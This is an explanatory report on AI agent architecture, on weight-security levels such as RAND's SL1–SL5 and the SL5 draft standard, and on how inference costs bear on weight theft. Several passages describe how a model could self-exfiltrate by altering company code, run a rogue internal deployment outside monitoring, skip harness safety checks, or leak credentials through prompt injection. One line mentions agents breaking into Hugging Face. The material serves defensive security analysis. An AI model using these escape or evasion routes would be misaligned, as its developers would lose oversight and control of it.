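# AI agents built from repeated model calls, and whether guarding the model weights still contains them

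## Model weights, model calls and how an agent is built from them

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model over many steps to pursue a goal, such as repairing software or sorting a company's support requests. The model only turns text into more text. Conventional software around it, called a harness or sometimes a scaffold, keeps a record of what the agent has done and lets it run commands or log in to other services. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the guide to the company's coding agent, describes the harness as the layer that supplies the tools and manages the text the model sees.

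Much security planning for advanced AI focuses on one part of this arrangement, the model's weights, which are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. This planning assumes that a dangerous model can do little outside its developer's control as long as nobody else obtains the files containing those numbers. How well this assumption, here called weight containment, holds for agents depends on where each part of an agent is located and who can access it.

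### Weights and single calls

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that does arithmetic with them. Training, which can take months on thousands of chips, adjusts the weights until the model's output is useful. The result is a set of files that anyone able to read them can copy. The copy works exactly as well as the original, which stays in place, so a theft may go unnoticed. The size of the files is only a modest obstacle. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, would fill a terabyte, which takes a little over two hours to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. The thief would then need enough specialised chips to load the files and perform inference, which means running a trained model to get answers.

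A model call is one request for inference. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes a call to one of OpenAI's models. The server converts the incoming text, called the prompt, into tokens, which are integers that stand for words or pieces of words. The model processes these and produces new tokens one at a time, which the server converts back into text. This process does not change the weights, so the model's output can reflect an earlier exchange only if the caller includes that exchange in the new prompt.

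A model keeps no record of earlier calls, so Anthropic tells developers who use its Messages API, the interface through which other programs call Claude, to send the full conversation with every request. They may include replies that Claude never wrote. Claude receives only the history the caller supplies and has no record of its own to check it against.

Providers can store conversations for the caller, but the model still has no memory of its own. Anthropic has a trial feature that keeps a conversation on its servers, where it expires five minutes after the last request, and OpenAI's interface accepts a pointer to an earlier response.

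### The agent loop

An agent gets from single calls to sustained work by means of a loop. The idea became familiar through ReAct, a 2022 research method that had a model alternate between written reasoning and actions, and through AutoGPT, a 2023 open-source program that kept calling a model in pursuit of a goal its user had typed in. Current harnesses are much more elaborate, but they share the same cycle:

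1. The harness builds a prompt from its standing instructions, a list of available tools, the user's request and the history so far.
2. It sends the prompt to the model and receives the model's output.
3. It checks the output for a tool call, meaning a request in a fixed format to run a command, read a file, search the web and so on.
4. If it finds one, the harness carries out the action, provided that its permission rules allow it.
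5. It adds the request and the result to the history, and returns to the first step.

The loop ends when the model's output contains no tool call, and the harness then shows that output to the user.

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* gives an example in which a user asks an agent to fix the failing tests in a file. The model's first output is a request to run the tests, and the harness returns three failures. The second is a request to read two files. The third is a request to edit one of those files and run the tests again, and all three pass. The fourth output only reports the fix, so the loop stops. Longer tasks can chain dozens of tool calls. A developer can cap the number of rounds or the money spent, but neither cap is on by default, and an agent with a vague assignment can run for a long time.

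Codex CLI, the OpenAI coding agent that Bolin works on, has a production harness that runs on the user's own computer. Before the first call, it gathers instructions written for the particular model, definitions of the tools, a description of the sandbox (the restricted environment in which commands run), any instructions the user has saved, and the current folder. It then adds the user's request and sends everything to OpenAI. If the model responds with a command to display a project's README file, Codex runs it locally, adds the file's contents to what it sent before, and sends everything again. The sandbox applies only to the command-line tool that comes with Codex, so tools that a user connects from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits.

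Codex doesn't use the option of keeping the history on OpenAI's server between calls, partly to support customers who have arranged for OpenAI to retain none of their data. For these customers, the weights are at OpenAI and the history is on their own machines.

Resending everything adds up quickly. Take an agent whose first prompt is 5,000 tokens long and whose prompt grows by 1,000 tokens at each later call. Call number *k* sends 5,000 + 1,000 × (*k* − 1) tokens, so the 200th call sends 204,000. Over all 200 calls the harness sends

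200 × 5,000 + 1,000 × (199 × 200 ÷ 2) = 20,900,000 tokens.

Only about 204,000 of these tokens are distinct, so the harness has sent each one roughly a hundred times on average. The total number of tokens sent grows with the square of the number of calls, as Bolin acknowledges for Codex. The amount of computation grows more slowly, because the provider can reuse earlier work when a prompt begins exactly as the previous one did. For this reason, Codex's developers take some care to keep the beginning of the prompt unchanged.

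### How an agent remembers more than one prompt can hold

Every model has a context window, the most text it can handle in one call, counting both input and output. In the example above, the prompt alone would fill a 200,000-token window at the 196th call, so the harness has to summarise the conversation before then, which engineers call compaction. Codex does this automatically once the conversation passes a set length, replacing the old history with a shorter list of items. If the harness in the example compacts once, at 150,000 tokens, and restarts from a prompt of 10,000, the total for the 200 calls falls from 20.9 million tokens to about 13.4 million, including the call that writes the summary.

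Larger windows postpone the problem. With a million-token window, the same agent would make nearly a thousand calls before filling it and would send about half a billion tokens in total. In *Long-running Agents*, a blog post on current practice, Osmani expects that a 24-hour run will not fit in any window now planned, and notes that models tend to perform worse well before the window is full.

Compaction loses information, which may include instructions from early in a session, so Anthropic advises users to put lasting rules in a separate file that the harness inserts into every request. An alternative is to clear the window and start a new agent with a written handover of the current state and next steps. Anthropic found this necessary with an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tended to wrap up its work early as the window filled, even after compaction. This tendency largely went away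 with Claude Opus 4.5, and the engineer running the project dropped the resets. The best way to manage an agent's memory depends partly on the model, but in both designs the memory is text that the harness stores and feeds back to the model.

Much of that text sits in ordinary files. Claude Code writes each message, tool use and result to a plain-text file in the user's home folder, and the user can reopen the session from that file or copy it into a new session. Claude Code also keeps a file of lessons from earlier work and loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, whichever is less, when a session starts. OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents*, a guide to a toolkit for building agents, describes a similar scheme. When a session closes, the software extracts summaries and lessons from it and merges them into two files. A later run starts with the shorter file in its prompt, and the agent can search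 the longer one when earlier work looks relevant. Neither system retrains the model to store or reuse this text. Anyone who can copy or edit the files can copy or change what the agent "knows" about its task.

Harnesses can also divide the work. A subagent is a second loop that the main agent starts for a subtask. It normally begins with a fresh history and returns only its final response, so the main agent's prompt grows by a few paragraphs instead of by the subagent's full transcript. Anthropic also offers agent teams, an experimental feature in which several independent sessions share a task list and can message each other. Stopping one session would not by itself remove the task list from the others.

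The largest published example among these sources is a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a processor can run. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, by the Anthropic researcher Carlini, describes how sixteen agents wrote one over two weeks. Carlini ran each agent in a short script that started a new Claude Code session whenever the last one finished. Each session began with no history in a fresh container, an isolated software environment. No single session could have held the whole project in its context window, but none needed to, because the agents shared a code repository where they kept progress files, lists of failed approaches, and small text files marking which agent was working on what. The project took nearly 2,000 sessions and 2 billion input tokens, or around a million input tokens per session, and cost just under $20,000. The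 finished compiler had 100,000 lines of code and could compile the Linux kernel.

Restarting an agent no longer requires a script on someone's own computer. Anthropic sells scheduled tasks, which run a saved prompt as often as hourly or in response to an outside event, such as a proposed code change. The tasks normally run on Anthropic's cloud, so they continue when the user's laptop is closed, and each run is a new session. The owner can pause the schedule, and an organisation's administrators can switch the feature off for everybody. Such an agent may not be running for most of the day, and between runs only the prompt, the schedule and permission to make model calls persist.

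### Three servers, and what a break-in at each would give

Redwood Research's *A basic systems architecture for AI agents that do autonomous research* argues that speaking of the machine an agent "runs on" hides the facts that matter most for security. Redwood, an AI safety research organisation, expects even fairly careless developers to spread a large agent system over at least three computers, because that is the convenient way to build it. Inference chips are expensive, so many services share them, and one central harness can direct many machines that run code.

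| Server | What it holds | What an intruder gains | What the intruder still lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference server | The weights and the chips that run them | Model calls that nobody else monitors, and a copy of the weights if the files can get out | The agent's saved history, files and most credentials |
| Harness server | The loop, the history and notes, the safety checks, access to the model | The power to read or rewrite the agent's memory, skip the checks and make model calls | The weights |
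| Execution server (the sandbox) | Working files, and whatever network access and keys the agent has there | Those files and keys, and a computer on which to run programs | The weights and the official loop, unless somebody has put them there |

Redwood's example is an agent that runs on a laptop and uses Claude. Claude's weights are in Anthropic's data centre. The agent's commands run on the laptop, which has no special access to that data centre, so the agent is no better placed to steal the weights than any outside hacker.

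An agent working inside an AI company is closer to the weights, but Redwood still sees several barriers to copying them out. The execution server does not need a connection fast enough to upload files as large as the weights, and the inference server has no reason to open outgoing connections. Redwood thinks the most promising way for a model to copy out its own weights, known as self-exfiltration, is to alter the company's code or infrastructure. An agent that writes software for the company could submit a change that moves the weights to the harness server and from there to the internet. Redwood calls some of the more direct attacks easy to prevent, but it is judging a design on paper. That judgement seems somewhat optimistic where the same agents can edit the configuration files that contain the network rules.

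The harness server is the natural place for safety checks. Before carrying out an action, the harness can send the proposed action to a weaker model that the company trusts more, then run it, refer it to a person or discard it. An intruder who controls the harness can remove this check and keep using the model through the normal interface. At the inference server, the intruder's calls may look like the agent's usual work.

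Much recent engineering effort has gone into the boundary between harness and sandbox. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes how the company's hosted agents at first kept everything in one container, including the credentials. An attacker could then use prompt injection, planting instructions in text the agent would read, to make the agent reveal its own access tokens. With those tokens the attacker could start new, unrestricted sessions and give them work. Anthropic's engineers then moved the harness out of the container and put the tokens where code in the sandbox cannot reach them. For outside services, a separate program fetches the credential from a vault and makes the request, so even the harness never handles the credential. OpenAI's *The next evolution of the Agents SDK* (2026) gives the same reason for the same separation, and tells developers to assume that attackers will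 attempt both prompt injection and data theft.

Some agents have a different layout. Codex CLI and Claude Code can run the harness and the commands on one personal computer, while the weights remain elsewhere. In that setup, an intruder on the computer may get the history, the notes and the login together.

Redwood also describes rogue internal deployment, a failure in which the weights never leave the company. A model starts an unauthorised agent on the developer's own machines, without the intended safety measures. If the execution server holds a copy of the weights for research, the new agent can use that copy, and by default nobody outside the machine can monitor the calls. If the agent must use the shared inference server instead, the company can inspect the requests and has a good chance of noticing a crude attempt.

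### The case for guarding the weights

These complications weaken the argument for weight containment less than they might seem to, because every new decision an agent makes requires inference, and inference requires the weights. Between calls, an agent only runs conventional programs it has already started. If a developer holds the only copies of the weights, it can refuse further calls, and every agent built on that model stops at its next step. The agents' histories, notes and passwords remain as text files, with no model to act on them.

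Guarding the weights is also more practical than guarding agent state, which may sit on millions of laptops and rented servers that nobody can guard in full. The weights of an unreleased model sit on machines that its developer chooses, and their size makes them slower to smuggle out than a password. Their theft is also permanent, because the developer cannot cancel a stolen copy as it could a stolen password, or monitor what the copy does. It makes sense that RAND, an American research organisation, based its five security levels for AI developers on protecting the weights.

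The argument depends on two further conditions. First, the developer has to use its control, which means picking out the harmful calls from millions of legitimate ones and cutting them off in time. Securing the weight files doesn't help with this, because the inference server responds in the same way to an approved customer and to someone using that customer's stolen key. Second, the agent must be unable to continue with a different model. If a capable model's weights are already public, no single company can block calls to it.

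### Three parts that move separately

An agent can usefully be treated as having three parts: the weights, the agent state and access to inference. Each can move or change hands while the other two stay where they are.

A thief who copies the weights from an inference server gets the model without any agent's logins, tasks or record of unfinished work. The theft may be disastrous for other reasons, but the agents that were using the model keep running as before.

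Agent state can move without the weights, and commercial products rely on this. In the hosted system that Anthropic describes, a log outside the harness records every event, so when a harness crashes, a new one reads the log and resumes from the last entry. Users of Anthropic's developer toolkit can copy session transcripts to their own storage and continue them on a different computer. OpenAI's toolkit restores a saved agent in a fresh container if the old one fails. Engineers built these features for reliability, but they also mean that destroying the machine where an agent was working may not end the agent.

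Access to inference usually takes the form of a credential, a short string of characters. Its owner can lend it, lose it or have it stolen in seconds, and the provider can revoke it about as fast. A user can also switch an agent from one model to another. Codex, for example, lets the user change the address to which it sends its calls, so InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) describes the harness as independent of any particular model, provided the model has a compatible interface.

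Changing an agent's model has drawbacks. Codex encrypts some of what it stores, including the model's reasoning and part of each compacted history, and OpenAI's servers decrypt it. An agent that moved to another provider would presumably lose those items and keep the plain text. OpenAI also says that harnesses designed to work with any model don't get the most out of the leading ones. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this claim, but Anthropic's experience with context resets suggests the same thing. An agent moved to another model may well be less capable than the original, but it could still have the same goal, notes and passwords.

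### Four questions to ask of any case

An agent's parts can move separately, so when an agent gets out of control, asking only whether anyone stole the weights is too narrow. Four questions cover more, and they apply equally to a laboratory experiment, a consumer product and an intrusion such as the one in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

1. **Where were the weights?** They may have stayed on the developer's servers, moved to a machine that the agent or an attacker controlled, or been public from the start.
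2. **Where was the agent's memory?** This includes instructions, history, notes and credentials, and there may be several copies. The answer determines what somebody would need in order to restart the agent.
3. **Who could stop the model calls?** It could be the provider, the account holder, the owner of the chips or nobody in particular. Having the power is also different from knowing that there is a reason to use it.
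4. **What ended the activity, or would have ended it?** Weight containment predicts that control of the weights will be decisive. A cancelled password, a spending limit, a deleted file or a person closing a program would each count as a different answer.

Carlini's compiler project, which was harmless and authorised, shows that an agent's weights and memory can be in separate places. The weights were on the servers behind Anthropic's paid interface. The memory was in a code repository, and each session's container was disposable. Carlini could stop the calls by shutting down the scripts, and Anthropic could stop them by refusing the calls. The scripts had no stopping point, though Carlini reports that one agent accidentally ended its own loop by issuing a command that killed the program running it. If Anthropic had cut off access, all sixteen agents would have halted at their next call. But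 the repository would have survived, with nearly everything a new session needed to resume the work on Claude or, with a different harness, on another company's model.

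## The security levels for protecting model weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) turned weight containment into a detailed security plan. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff from leading AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights. They then sorted attackers into five classes and proposed five levels of security to match. RAND offers the levels as benchmarks for security teams to adapt, not as a complete standard or a compliance regime. Other organisations adopted the vocabulary anyway, and one group has since started turning the highest level into a formal standard.

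### Why RAND singled out the weights

Model weights need protection partly because stealing them lets someone skip the work of training a model. Building a leading model from scratch takes training data, algorithms and an enormous amount of computing. RAND cites estimates of $78 million in training costs for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights needs only chips for inference and the model's architecture (the layout of its calculations), which they might work out from the weights themselves.

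Weights are also more practical to guard than architectures or training data. An engineer can memorize an architecture, and training data often comes from public sources. The weights of a leading model fill terabytes, and few people need unrestricted access to them. Most work with a model only involves sending inputs and receiving outputs, so a company can put the files behind a narrow interface without stopping that work.

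RAND leaves out several problems that it acknowledges are important. It does not cover models whose weights are already public, because guarding one copy of a public file achieves nothing. It also excludes tampering with a model, plans for limiting the damage after a theft, and the misuse of legitimate interfaces. The last omission is the most serious for agents, which need only a valid credential to make model calls.

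### The 38 routes and the five classes of attacker

The 38 routes fall into nine categories. Many would be familiar to any company's security staff, such as unpatched software, stolen passwords, or a forgotten copy of the data on a badly protected server. Others involve suppliers, bribery, extortion, planting a trained candidate among job applicants, or an armed break-in. RAND found real-world examples for the vast majority of the 38. Some of the tools are cheap, such as a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of the device it plugs into.

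Five attack routes are specific to AI. In model extraction, an attacker reconstructs the weights from the model's outputs. In distillation, the attacker trains a new model to imitate those outputs. Both can work through ordinary model calls. In a third route, prompt-triggered code execution, an input to the model makes a computer run the attacker's commands.

Attackers are divided into five classes. The weakest are amateurs, followed by opportunistic professionals and then a mixed group of crime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees. The fourth class is the routine operations of leading state hacking groups, and the fifth is the few operations that the most capable states prioritize. The experts estimated how likely a single operation from each class would be to succeed by each route against an ordinary technology company. For bribery, they estimated at most 20% for the two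 weakest classes, 60–80% for the next two and more than 80% for the fifth. Eight of the 38 routes appear to be feasible for states but out of reach for the three weakest classes.

These scores are rounded impressions from experts, who agreed much less about states than about criminals. RAND thinks the threat may well be worse than the scores indicate, because most advanced state operations never become public.

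### What each level asks for

Each level includes everything in the levels below it. The table gives the main additions.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers making untargeted attempts | Encrypted weights, a log of who opened them, login with more than a password |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks of moderate effort | Weights on servers only, never on laptops; stronger encryption; an outside security review |
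| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | A few central storage sites; interfaces that make copying hard; two people to approve changes to sensitive code; two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking groups | Physically separate storage; hardware limits on outgoing data; chips that decrypt the weights only inside a sealed area; four independent layers |
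| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A fully isolated network or purpose-built tamperproof devices; armed guards; nobody alone with the system; eight independent layers |

SL2 consists mostly of ordinary good practice, applied everywhere. It is not designed to stop insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks to a company at that level.

SL3 changes how researchers work. RAND suggests that no more than 20 people should be able to copy the weights and no more than 50 should work with them directly, on an isolated network. Another 100 could run their own code on the weights through an interface that limits the output. Much popular software for debugging models and studying their internals would break these rules, because it gives the user full access to the weights.

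SL3 requires two people to approve changes to sensitive code. This rule is relevant to the escape route that Redwood Research considers most promising, a software change that moves the weights out. At SL4, changes to the interface around the weights must also wait at least 24 hours, so that others have time to see and block them. This protection depends on reviewers reading the changes properly, which becomes harder as agents write more of the code.

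The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2. Their views on the top two levels ranged from thinking that SL3 would stop everybody to thinking that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5 because some of the necessary equipment did not exist.

### From a benchmark to a draft standard

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, is trying to close that gap. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published the first draft of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in March. The online edition, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), was updated in June and has 43 specific security requirements, called controls, in ten families. They supplement a catalogue of controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that high-security organisations already use.

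The draft concentrates on measures that take years to arrange. A chip's security features have to be in the design before manufacturing starts, so an AI company must negotiate them with the chipmaker long before it can buy the chip. Buildings would have to follow an adapted version of the rules for American intelligence facilities, with radio shielding, interlocking entrance doors and generally no windows. Staff would go through one of five grades of vetting, though Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private companies can vet people well enough without government help. They want AI companies to be ready by 2028 or 2029 to activate SL5 within six months of deciding to.

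The design centres on "weight enclaves", which hold the weights and the few systems that need direct access to them. Only tested and cryptographically signed code may run there. Neither the enclaves nor the larger research network around them is connected to the internet. Each enclave must fit in one building, and any transfer too large for its outgoing limit must be made on encrypted physical media. These requirements may rule out training one model across several sites, which the draft lists as an open question.

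The Institute for Security and Technology says on its undated project page, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, that no leading laboratory is at SL5. It expects that, on the present path, AI will automate AI research before anyone reaches that level. In 2025 the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, compared the companies' security promises with RAND's levels and found them well below SL5. Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for a model that would substantially increase someone's ability to cause a mass-casualty event. OpenAI had committed to no concrete security measures even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely.

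IFP was arguing for a national programme to reach SL5, so it had a reason to stress the shortfall. Companies can also revise their policies quickly. A published commitment is weak evidence about a company's security, because the company may have stronger defences than it promises or may fail to deliver what it has promised. Only a demanding outside test would show which is the case.

### What a limit on outgoing data can stop

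The limit on outgoing data relies most directly on the weights being large. If the connection out of a storage site is physically too slow to send the files in any useful time, a thief who has defeated every other defence still cannot send them out over it. Thiergart and colleagues value this hard cap because it works even when nobody notices the attack.

Take the trillion-weight, one-terabyte model from the earlier example, this time behind a connection that carries one megabyte a second:

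1,000,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 1,000,000 bytes per second = 1,000,000 seconds, or about 11.6 days.

At roughly four bytes of text per token, the saved state of an agent whose history fills a 200,000-token context window is 0.8 megabytes. The same connection carries this in 0.8 seconds, while the weights are 1.25 million times as large and take proportionally longer.

RAND's own example limits are much tighter than a megabyte a second. The next table applies them to the same two files.

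| Limit on outgoing data | Time for 1 terabyte of weights | Time for 0.8 megabytes of agent state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 megabyte a second (illustration) | 11.6 days | 0.8 seconds |
| 400 kilobytes an hour (SL3 example) | 285 years | 2 hours |
| 5% of the size of the weights a year (SL4 example) | 20 years | 8 minutes |
| 50 gigabytes a month (SL5) | 20 months | 40 seconds |

The limits cover different things, so they do not tighten steadily from one level to the next. The SL3 figure applies to a server where researchers run their own code, and the SL4 figure applies to every network connection of a storage site. The SL5 figure covers everything that leaves an isolated network, including discs and paper. Several people must approve each removal, so the 40 seconds is only an average rate.

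A thief may also need less than the whole terabyte. Models often still work acceptably when compressed to half a byte per weight, and part of a model may be enough to be dangerous. RAND therefore recommends assuming that a thief needs at most a tenth of the model's actual size. Stealing 100 gigabytes would take 28 hours at a megabyte a second, and two years under the SL4 limit. Those delays are still useful, at least if somebody is monitoring the connection.

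Such limits may greatly restrict normal use. Five per cent of a terabyte a year is about 1,600 bytes, or 400 tokens, a second, shared among everyone whose requests go to that storage site. A company serving millions of customers could hardly work within that limit unless it split the service over a great many sites. Some of RAND's experts thought output limits extremely useful and compatible with legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and very damaging to it.

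The bandwidth limit does not help contain agent state at any setting, because an agent's notes are the same kind of text as a model's answers, and a connection fast enough for the answers is fast enough for the notes. The harness also stores most of the state outside the inference server, where the limit does not apply. To save bandwidth, Thiergart and colleagues even suggest in the draft standard that a powerful model send high-level research plans out of the enclave for less capable models to carry out. The plan then moves to a different model while the weights stay where they are.

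An SL5 laboratory would still have some control over agent state through the isolation of the larger research network. An agent there could not send its notes to a rented server, and an outsider who stole a credential for the model would have no connection on which to use it. This protection is considerable, but most current agents could not work under such isolation because they need email, websites and other companies' services.

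### Secrets that do not fit in one file

RAND researchers have since studied another asset that is small and hard to confine, the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, July 2026). Unlike weights, these insights "generally cannot be isolated as a single digital artifact". They are spread over source code, documents, messages and people's memories, and some would fit into a few lines of code or a short conversation.

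Algorithmic insights are also worth stealing. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given level of language model performance about every eight months, nearly a threefold gain each year. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 routes by which attackers could obtain such insights, and define five security levels for them, parallel to those for weights. A company would need both sets of protections, though it might reasonably choose a high level for its weights and a lower one for its insights.

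Output limits do little to protect secrets this small, so the main defence is to divide them up. At each higher level, fewer people and machines hold any complete insight, and projects are more strictly separated. The top two levels could require isolated facilities and restrictions on travel and conversation, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect to hurt productivity more than the equivalent protection for weights.

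Agent state resembles these insights, and the two overlap when an agent does AI research, because its prompts, notes and failed experiments will contain some of the company's best ideas in plain text. The same remedy could work for agents if the company gave each one only the files and credentials it needs for its task. This would limit what any single agent could leak or carry away, but it would also make the agent less useful on work that crosses projects.

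### Tampering, and the case for putting theft first

An attacker might tamper with the weights without stealing them, for example by adding a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to some trigger. IFP warns that a hostile state could plant one for use in a future war. The backdoor would not reduce the developer's profits in the meantime, so the developer has little commercial reason to look for it.

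Agents add a further problem because much of their output is code that other people run. If someone has tampered with the model, the agent may write vulnerabilities into thousands of programs. Securing the weight files would not stop an attacker from getting a similar result by altering the agent's instructions or notes instead.

The usual argument for putting theft first is that it is irreversible. RAND counts one case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time was "irreversibly leaked", citing press reports about Meta and the French company Mistral. By contrast, a developer that discovers tampering can restore a clean copy of the model if it has kept one.

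This argument is good for the weights but weaker for the code the model has already written. Restoring the model does not repair that code, some of which may be running on customers' machines, and nobody will restore anything until the tampering is discovered. A company that can afford only one project could sensibly start with preventing theft, but it would be a mistake to use that as a reason to postpone work on tampering, particularly once agents are writing the company's own security software.

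In their draft standard, Thiergart and colleagues aim to protect the integrity and availability of models as well as their secrecy. They would hold all outside data in a separate area until it passes a check for planted attacks, but they concede that nobody can yet reliably detect such attacks by a sophisticated attacker.

### Harnesses, credentials and misuse of model calls

RAND's recommendations on credentials mainly concern employees whose accounts could lead an attacker to the weights. At SL2, for example, sensitive access requires a physical security key. SL3 also limits how quickly each customer credential can be used to make model calls, in order to slow down model extraction. RAND estimates that even at 100 tokens a second, an attacker would probably need months to extract all the weights. A cap at that rate would still allow one credential 8.6 million tokens a day, which is plenty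 for an agent.

Other parts of SL3 come closer to controlling inference. The developer should monitor requests, block those that seek dangerous content or try to break into systems, and suspend accounts in severe cases. It should look for unusual patterns across a user's sessions and between users, since an attacker may spread the work over many accounts. For sufficiently capable models, it should offer no interface without this monitoring. RAND includes these measures to protect the weights, but they would probably do more than any storage rule to stop a harmful agent that uses a valid credential.

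RAND's levels have no separate category for the harness or for an agent's saved state. A server running the harness would presumably count as one of the "other sensitive assets" on the company's network and receive the general protections for those.

By 2026, security plans also considered the threat from agents themselves. Thiergart and colleagues describe a laboratory close to automating its own research as a main use for SL5, and treat a misaligned or compromised model as a kind of insider that might sabotage research or copy itself out. They expect defences against states to protect against much of this threat too, and leave measures specific to misaligned AI for a later version. In the meantime, AI models run experiments on confined machines outside the enclaves, where code can run without full human review because requiring it would slow the research too much.

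In such a laboratory, a rogue internal deployment of the kind Redwood describes would leave the weights in the enclave and keep the new agent's memory in files on the research network, where the rules on code are looser. The laboratory could stop the agent by refusing its calls at the enclave's approved interface, if someone identified them among the calls of legitimate research agents. The files would remain until someone found and deleted them. The limit on outgoing data would probably not interfere, because the enclave would send out the same kind of text as it does for authorised research.

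## What stolen weights are worth when agents need many calls

RAND's security levels assume that a thief gains a great deal by copying a model's weights. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord argued that this gain might be shrinking. Developers were getting better results by letting models compute for longer on each request, and a thief still has to pay for that computing. Agents add to this cost. Caparelli Piochi points out in *The Inference Gap* that a single agent task can take hundreds of model calls, each with long reasoning.

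### Ord's argument and its revision

In the first version of the argument, Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (February 2025), Ord supposes that developers stop increasing training compute at about the level of GPT-4 and instead use 100 times as much inference on each request. Stealing the weights then saves only the cost of training a GPT-4-level model, which was falling about fourfold a year. A thief who used the model as heavily as a leading company does would spend far more on inference than the theft had saved.

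Ord's rule of thumb is that a tenfold increase in inference is equivalent to about a fivefold increase in training (10^0.7 ≈ 5). A hundredfold increase in inference is therefore equivalent to roughly a 25-fold increase in training (10^1.4 ≈ 25), and the thief has to supply that extra inference. With current methods, extra inference stops helping at some point.

An appendix gives the total computing for a model over its lifetime. Leaving out the later stages of training, it is approximately *ND* + *dNI*, where *N* is the number of weights, *D* the number of tokens in the training data, *d* the number of requests the model answers and *I* the number of tokens per answer. The thief avoids the first term and pays the second, so the share of the total that the theft saves is

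*ND* ÷ (*ND* + *dNI*) = *D* ÷ (*D* + *dI*).

Ord's rough figures for a GPT-4-level model are 10 trillion training tokens and 1,000 tokens per answer. The table starts with these figures, then raises the tokens per answer a hundredfold.

| Requests the thief runs | Tokens per answer | Share of total computing saved by theft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,000 | 99.99% |
| 1 million | 100,000 | 99% |
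| 10 billion | 1,000 | 50% |
| 10 billion | 100,000 | 1% |

The argument works very well for the thief in the last row and hardly at all for the one in the second.

Ord revised *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025) in October. He moved the assumed plateau up to GPT-5 and changed the claim that inference scaling reduces the value of securing weights to say that it "somewhat" reduces it. He also added an exception, which probably explains the softer wording. A thief who wants excellent performance on only a few tasks, such as finding the information needed to obtain a chemical or biological weapon, can spend heavily on inference for each one. This makes more models good enough for the purpose, so the shift to inference could make weights more worth stealing for such a thief.

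### Computing that the developer has already spent

Ord's conclusion applies to inference in deployment, when people use the finished model. A developer can also use inference during training, by letting a model work on problems at length, keeping the best answers, and training a new model to produce answers of that quality directly. Ord considers the effects of this second use more ambiguous and doesn't extend the argument about theft to it. It seems fairly clear, though, that a thief would get the benefit of this extra computing, because the developer paid for it before the theft and the improvement is in the copied files.

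Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. A neural network suggested moves, and a search procedure called the network thousands of times to look further ahead. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the results of the search, and repeated the cycle for 40 days. With search, the final program had an estimated rating of 5,185, compared with the low 3,000s for the best human players. Without search, the network was rated 3,055, about the level of a professional. Somebody who stole the network could play at that level with very little computation, but would need enough computing power to run the search to reach 5,185.

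It is unclear how AI companies divide their computing between reinforcement learning (training by trial and feedback) and inference. Ord estimated from charts published by OpenAI that a developer needs about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match the benefit of 100 times more inference. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, agrees in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that inference often looks like the better use of computing. But it distrusts the 10,000 figure, which rests on a few data points from charts with no numbers on one axis. Companies do both, so a thief would get some of the improvement with the weights and would have to pay for inference to get the rest.

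### How many agents a thief could run

The number of agents depends on how quickly the thief's chips produce text:

agents at once = total tokens per second ÷ tokens per second per agent ÷ parallel attempts per task

Suppose a thief has 1,000 chips that each produce 500 tokens a second, and each agent uses 50 tokens a second. The thief can run 1,000 × 500 ÷ 50 = 10,000 agents. If each task needs 100 parallel attempts, the same chips do the work of only 100 agents. Ord gave the same proportion in a February 2025 Forethought publication, writing that a hundredfold increase in inference cuts the number of copies to 1%.

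Parallel attempts are useful when the thief can tell which one succeeded. If an agent has a 3% chance of success on each attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.97^100, or about 95%. This works for breaking into a computer, where success is obvious, but much less well for writing a strategy paper, where it isn't.

Better figures than the assumed ones became available in 2026. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how much text 3.4 million of Nvidia's Blackwell chips could produce if they all ran Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion weights. The answer depends on the length of the prompts:

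- With 8,000-token prompts, typical of general use, the chips would produce 20 billion tokens a second, or about 5,900 per chip.
- With 25,000 tokens, about the average for a coding agent, they would produce 6 billion, or about 1,800 per chip.
- With 128,000 tokens, they would produce 500 million, or about 150 per chip.

The assumed 500 tokens a second falls between the two figures for agents. The assumed speed of 50 tokens a second per agent is also reasonable, because the leading commercial models that Epoch AI checked ran at about 30 to 60. The next table keeps that speed and varies the number of chips, starting with one 72-chip rack.

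| Chips | Agents with 25,000-token prompts | The same, 100 attempts per task | Agents with 128,000-token prompts | The same, 100 attempts per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 2,500 | 25 | 210 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 35,000 | 350 | 2,900 | 29 |
| 100,000 | 3.5 million | 35,000 | 290,000 | 2,900 |

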